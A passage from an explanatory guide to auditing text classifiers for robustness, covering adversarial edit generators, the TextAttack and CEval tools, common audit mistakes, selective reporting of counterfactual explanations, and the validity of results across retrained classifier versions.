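The rule works for images because the allowed changes are tiny. In the main test on photographs, an attack could shift each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps, which people hardly notice, so the right label stays the same and any flip is a mistake. In text, changing one word can reverse the meaning, so a flip can be correct. If the rule covered all flips in the example, only one review in ten would count as robust, and the classifier would be penalised for correctly changing its label after Prompt rewrote review 6.

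The rule gives a sensible result when applied only to faulty flips, with five of the ten reviews passing. For edits that change the right label, the test must be reversed, so a review fails if the classifier keeps its old label. Requiring the classifier to give the right label to every edited version combines both tests. Seven reviews then fail, reviews 6 and 9 pass, and review 7 remains doubtful.

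Rating errors also add up under this rule. If raters mistake 3% of correct flips for faulty ones, and their errors are independent, a review with a correct flip from each of three generators has about a 9% chance of failing by mistake. It is therefore worth asking more raters about any review that fails because of a single flip.

Adding a generator can only lower the number of surviving texts, so two audits are comparable only if they use the same generators with the same settings. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test and don't claim that it finds every weakness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the public leaderboard RobustBench deals with this limit by listing each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its "best known" accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced. A text audit could likewise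 report the result for a fixed set of generators next to the worst result from any source, including human editors.

### Tools

TextAttack is a Python framework that includes more than fifteen published attacks on text classifiers, each called a recipe. It works with any classifier that accepts a list of texts and returns a score for each label. The current release on the package index PyPI is version 0.3.11, from August 2026. The developers still describe it as an alpha version, so a tester should record the version number.

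*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides each attack into four parts: a goal (such as any change of label), a set of constraints on the edits, a method for generating candidate edits, and a search method. Because the parts are interchangeable, a tester can apply the same limit on edit size to several attacks. The framework also stores the classifier's outputs so that it doesn't have to run the same query twice.

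Most of the recipes are designed to keep the meaning, so they are suitable for finding faulty flips but of little use for finding missed changes. A tester can look for those with the CEval library, which Nguyen and colleagues released as open-source Python code. It contains the four generators they compared, the human edits and the metrics. The tester still has to add the combined flip rate, the shortest edit for each text and the raters' labels.

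### How audits go wrong

Two generators can have similar flip rates but exploit different weaknesses. Morris and colleagues attacked an older type of neural network that labeled 77.3% of short film-review sentences correctly. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, cut its accuracy to 23.5%, and BAE, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT, cut it to 25.5%. Retraining the network on misspelled texts raised its accuracy under DeepWordBug by 21 points but under BAE by only 7. Comparing the two attacks' results on each text, and checking how much their edits overlapped, would have given an earlier warning that they were exploiting partly different weaknesses.

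The same network kept an accuracy of 64.6% under HotFlip and 2.2% under TextFooler. This gap does not show that TextFooler searches better, because the HotFlip recipe limits the number of words it may change and the TextFooler recipe does not. For this reason, TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing unmodified recipes. When its developers tightened the constraints on two synonym attacks so that the edits kept the meaning, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, so default settings can determine most of a result. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings in their benchmark may not suit the task.

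An audit can show how edit size affects the results by giving the flip rate at several limits. In the invented example, Mask has a flip rate of 70% and Swap 60% when edits of up to 15 tokens count. With a limit of 5 tokens, the edits in the table give Swap 60% and Mask 40%, while Prompt drops to zero. Mask might have found other short edits if it had searched under the lower limit, so the tester should rerun it before reporting the 40%. The limit also affects what each generator seems to add to the others. If the tester raised it to 35 tokens after seeing the results, Prompt's edit of review 7 would count, and on the edits in the table Mask would add nothing to the other two.

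A long list of generators may contain several that are nearly the same. TextAttack's versions of DeepWordBug and TextBugger make the same four kinds of character change and use the same search, and differ only in their constraints. BAE and BERT-Attack both take replacements from BERT and use the same search. Morris and colleagues note that every recipe forbids replacing stopwords, very common words such as "and". Unless the tester removed that constraint, no combination of these recipes could find edit B of the invented review from the first section, which changes "and" to "but".

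Near-duplicate generators distort the figures for what each generator adds. If the tester in the example ran a copy of Swap as a fourth generator, removing either Swap or its copy would lose no flips, so both would seem worthless, even though removing both would lose the flips on two reviews. The tester can identify such pairs by their high overlap in positions and words, then either treat them as a single generator or calculate the combined rate for every subset of generators.

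Averages can hide a group of texts on which the classifier does much worse. In the example, half the reviews have a faulty flip, but these include four of the five negative reviews and only one of the five positive ones. A company that uses the classifier to find complaints would care more about the rate among negative reviews. With groups this small, the difference is weak evidence, since dividing the five reviews with faulty flips at random between the two groups would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The tester needs enough texts in each group and has to define the groups in advance, because a search through many groups will usually find one that looks bad.

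The most serious mistake is to call a classifier robust because no generator changed its labels. One image classifier that Croce and Hein tested labeled 81.3% of ordinary photographs correctly. Projected gradient descent with the usual measure of error lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, but FAB, another attack, lowered it to 40.7%. The classifier was so confident that almost all its gradients were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, so gradient descent had no direction to follow. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its labels, made gradient descent much more effective. A text generator that relies on gradients might fail in the same way on an overconfident classifier, so the set should include at least one generator that needs only the classifier's labels.

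If several generators find no faulty flip in 100 randomly drawn texts, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the same procedure would find a faulty flip in at most about 3% of similar texts. This bound does not cover edits that the generators never tried. The report should therefore state the result as "no faulty flips found" and name the generators, the size limit and the number of queries.

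### Selective reporting

If the vendor of the classifier in the example published only Prompt's results, the report would show a 40% flip rate and no faulty flips. Anyone who reran Prompt with the same settings would get the same figures, but readers would not learn that half the reviews have a faulty flip.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for explanations of individual decisions. In its opening example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have been approved if she were male. The bank had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so it should have told her that instead, since it involves only one change.

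Hinns and colleagues take all the explanations that the methods under consideration produce for a case and rank them by a rule. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first. This definition requires a fixed rule, but a provider can also choose the rule after seeing the explanations and not disclose the one it really used, which they call omittance. In one of their examples, the explanation with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender. Under a standard distance on rescaled data, another explanation that leaves gender unchanged ranks first, at 1.025 against 1.044. A tester could change the ranking in the same way by switching from token counts to embedding similarity after seeing the edits.

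The researchers tested whether an outside auditor could detect a provider lying about how it chose explanations, using a classifier's decisions on Adult, a census dataset. Their hypothetical provider ran a randomised generator with ten different seeds and avoided every explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the seeds and the provider's stated rule for choosing explanations. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original, the auditor could detect the lie by rerunning the generator. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy, because many explanations tied for the fewest. The first 100 cases contained eight discrepancies. At that rate, ten randomly chosen cases would contain none 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding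 at least one.

Detection is harder if the auditor doesn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one with the ban on sensitive features and one without. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, the opposite of what the ban would be expected to cause. The generator stops at the first explanation that works, so chance affects the size of the changes as much as the ban does. An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting the ban unless the provider claims to use a very simple model, because a set of explanations may then imply a decision boundary that no such model could have.

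Even a perfect rerun shows only that the stated procedure can produce the reported results, not that the provider tried nothing else. Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance, for example by prescribing the seeds and requiring a stated computing budget. For a text audit, the provider could file its plan with a third party before the first run and later publish a log of every run it started.

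An outsider who can query the classifier is better placed than one who has only a report, because they do not need to prove that the vendor left something out. In the example, an auditor who ran Swap on the same reviews would find faulty flips whatever the vendor had done with its own results. Contracts and regulations that require audits should therefore give auditors access to the classifier and enough queries to run the generators they choose.

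### Results for one version of the classifier

Developers often retrain a classifier after an audit, and the edits that flipped the old version's predictions may not flip the new one's. To measure this, Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five neural networks on each of four tabular datasets and used eight methods to generate counterfactuals for each network. They made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, and checked whether the counterfactuals still received the intended label.

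The results depended heavily on the kind of change. Small random changes to a network's weights altered 0.95% of its predictions on average, and retraining on a resampled version of the data altered 4.9%. On the breast cancer dataset, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, the kind of change it was designed for, but only 11% survived retraining on the same data from a different random starting point. For Wachter and colleagues' method, the figures were 96% and 50%. A classifier can therefore keep nearly all its predictions on ordinary cases while many of its counterfactuals stop working.

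Counterfactuals further from the original case tended to stay valid longer, though distance alone didn't guarantee it. If text classifiers behave similarly, the shortest edits that flip the label may go out of date first. The percentages may not carry over to text, but the study gives good reason to record the exact classifier version with every audit result.

After an update to the classifier, a tester can run the old edits through the new version with little effort to see which known faults remain. If there are fewer flips, the classifier may have become more robust, or its decision boundary may simply have moved away from those particular edits. To find out which, the tester has to run all the generators again on the new version, with the same texts, limits and settings, and have people label the new flips.
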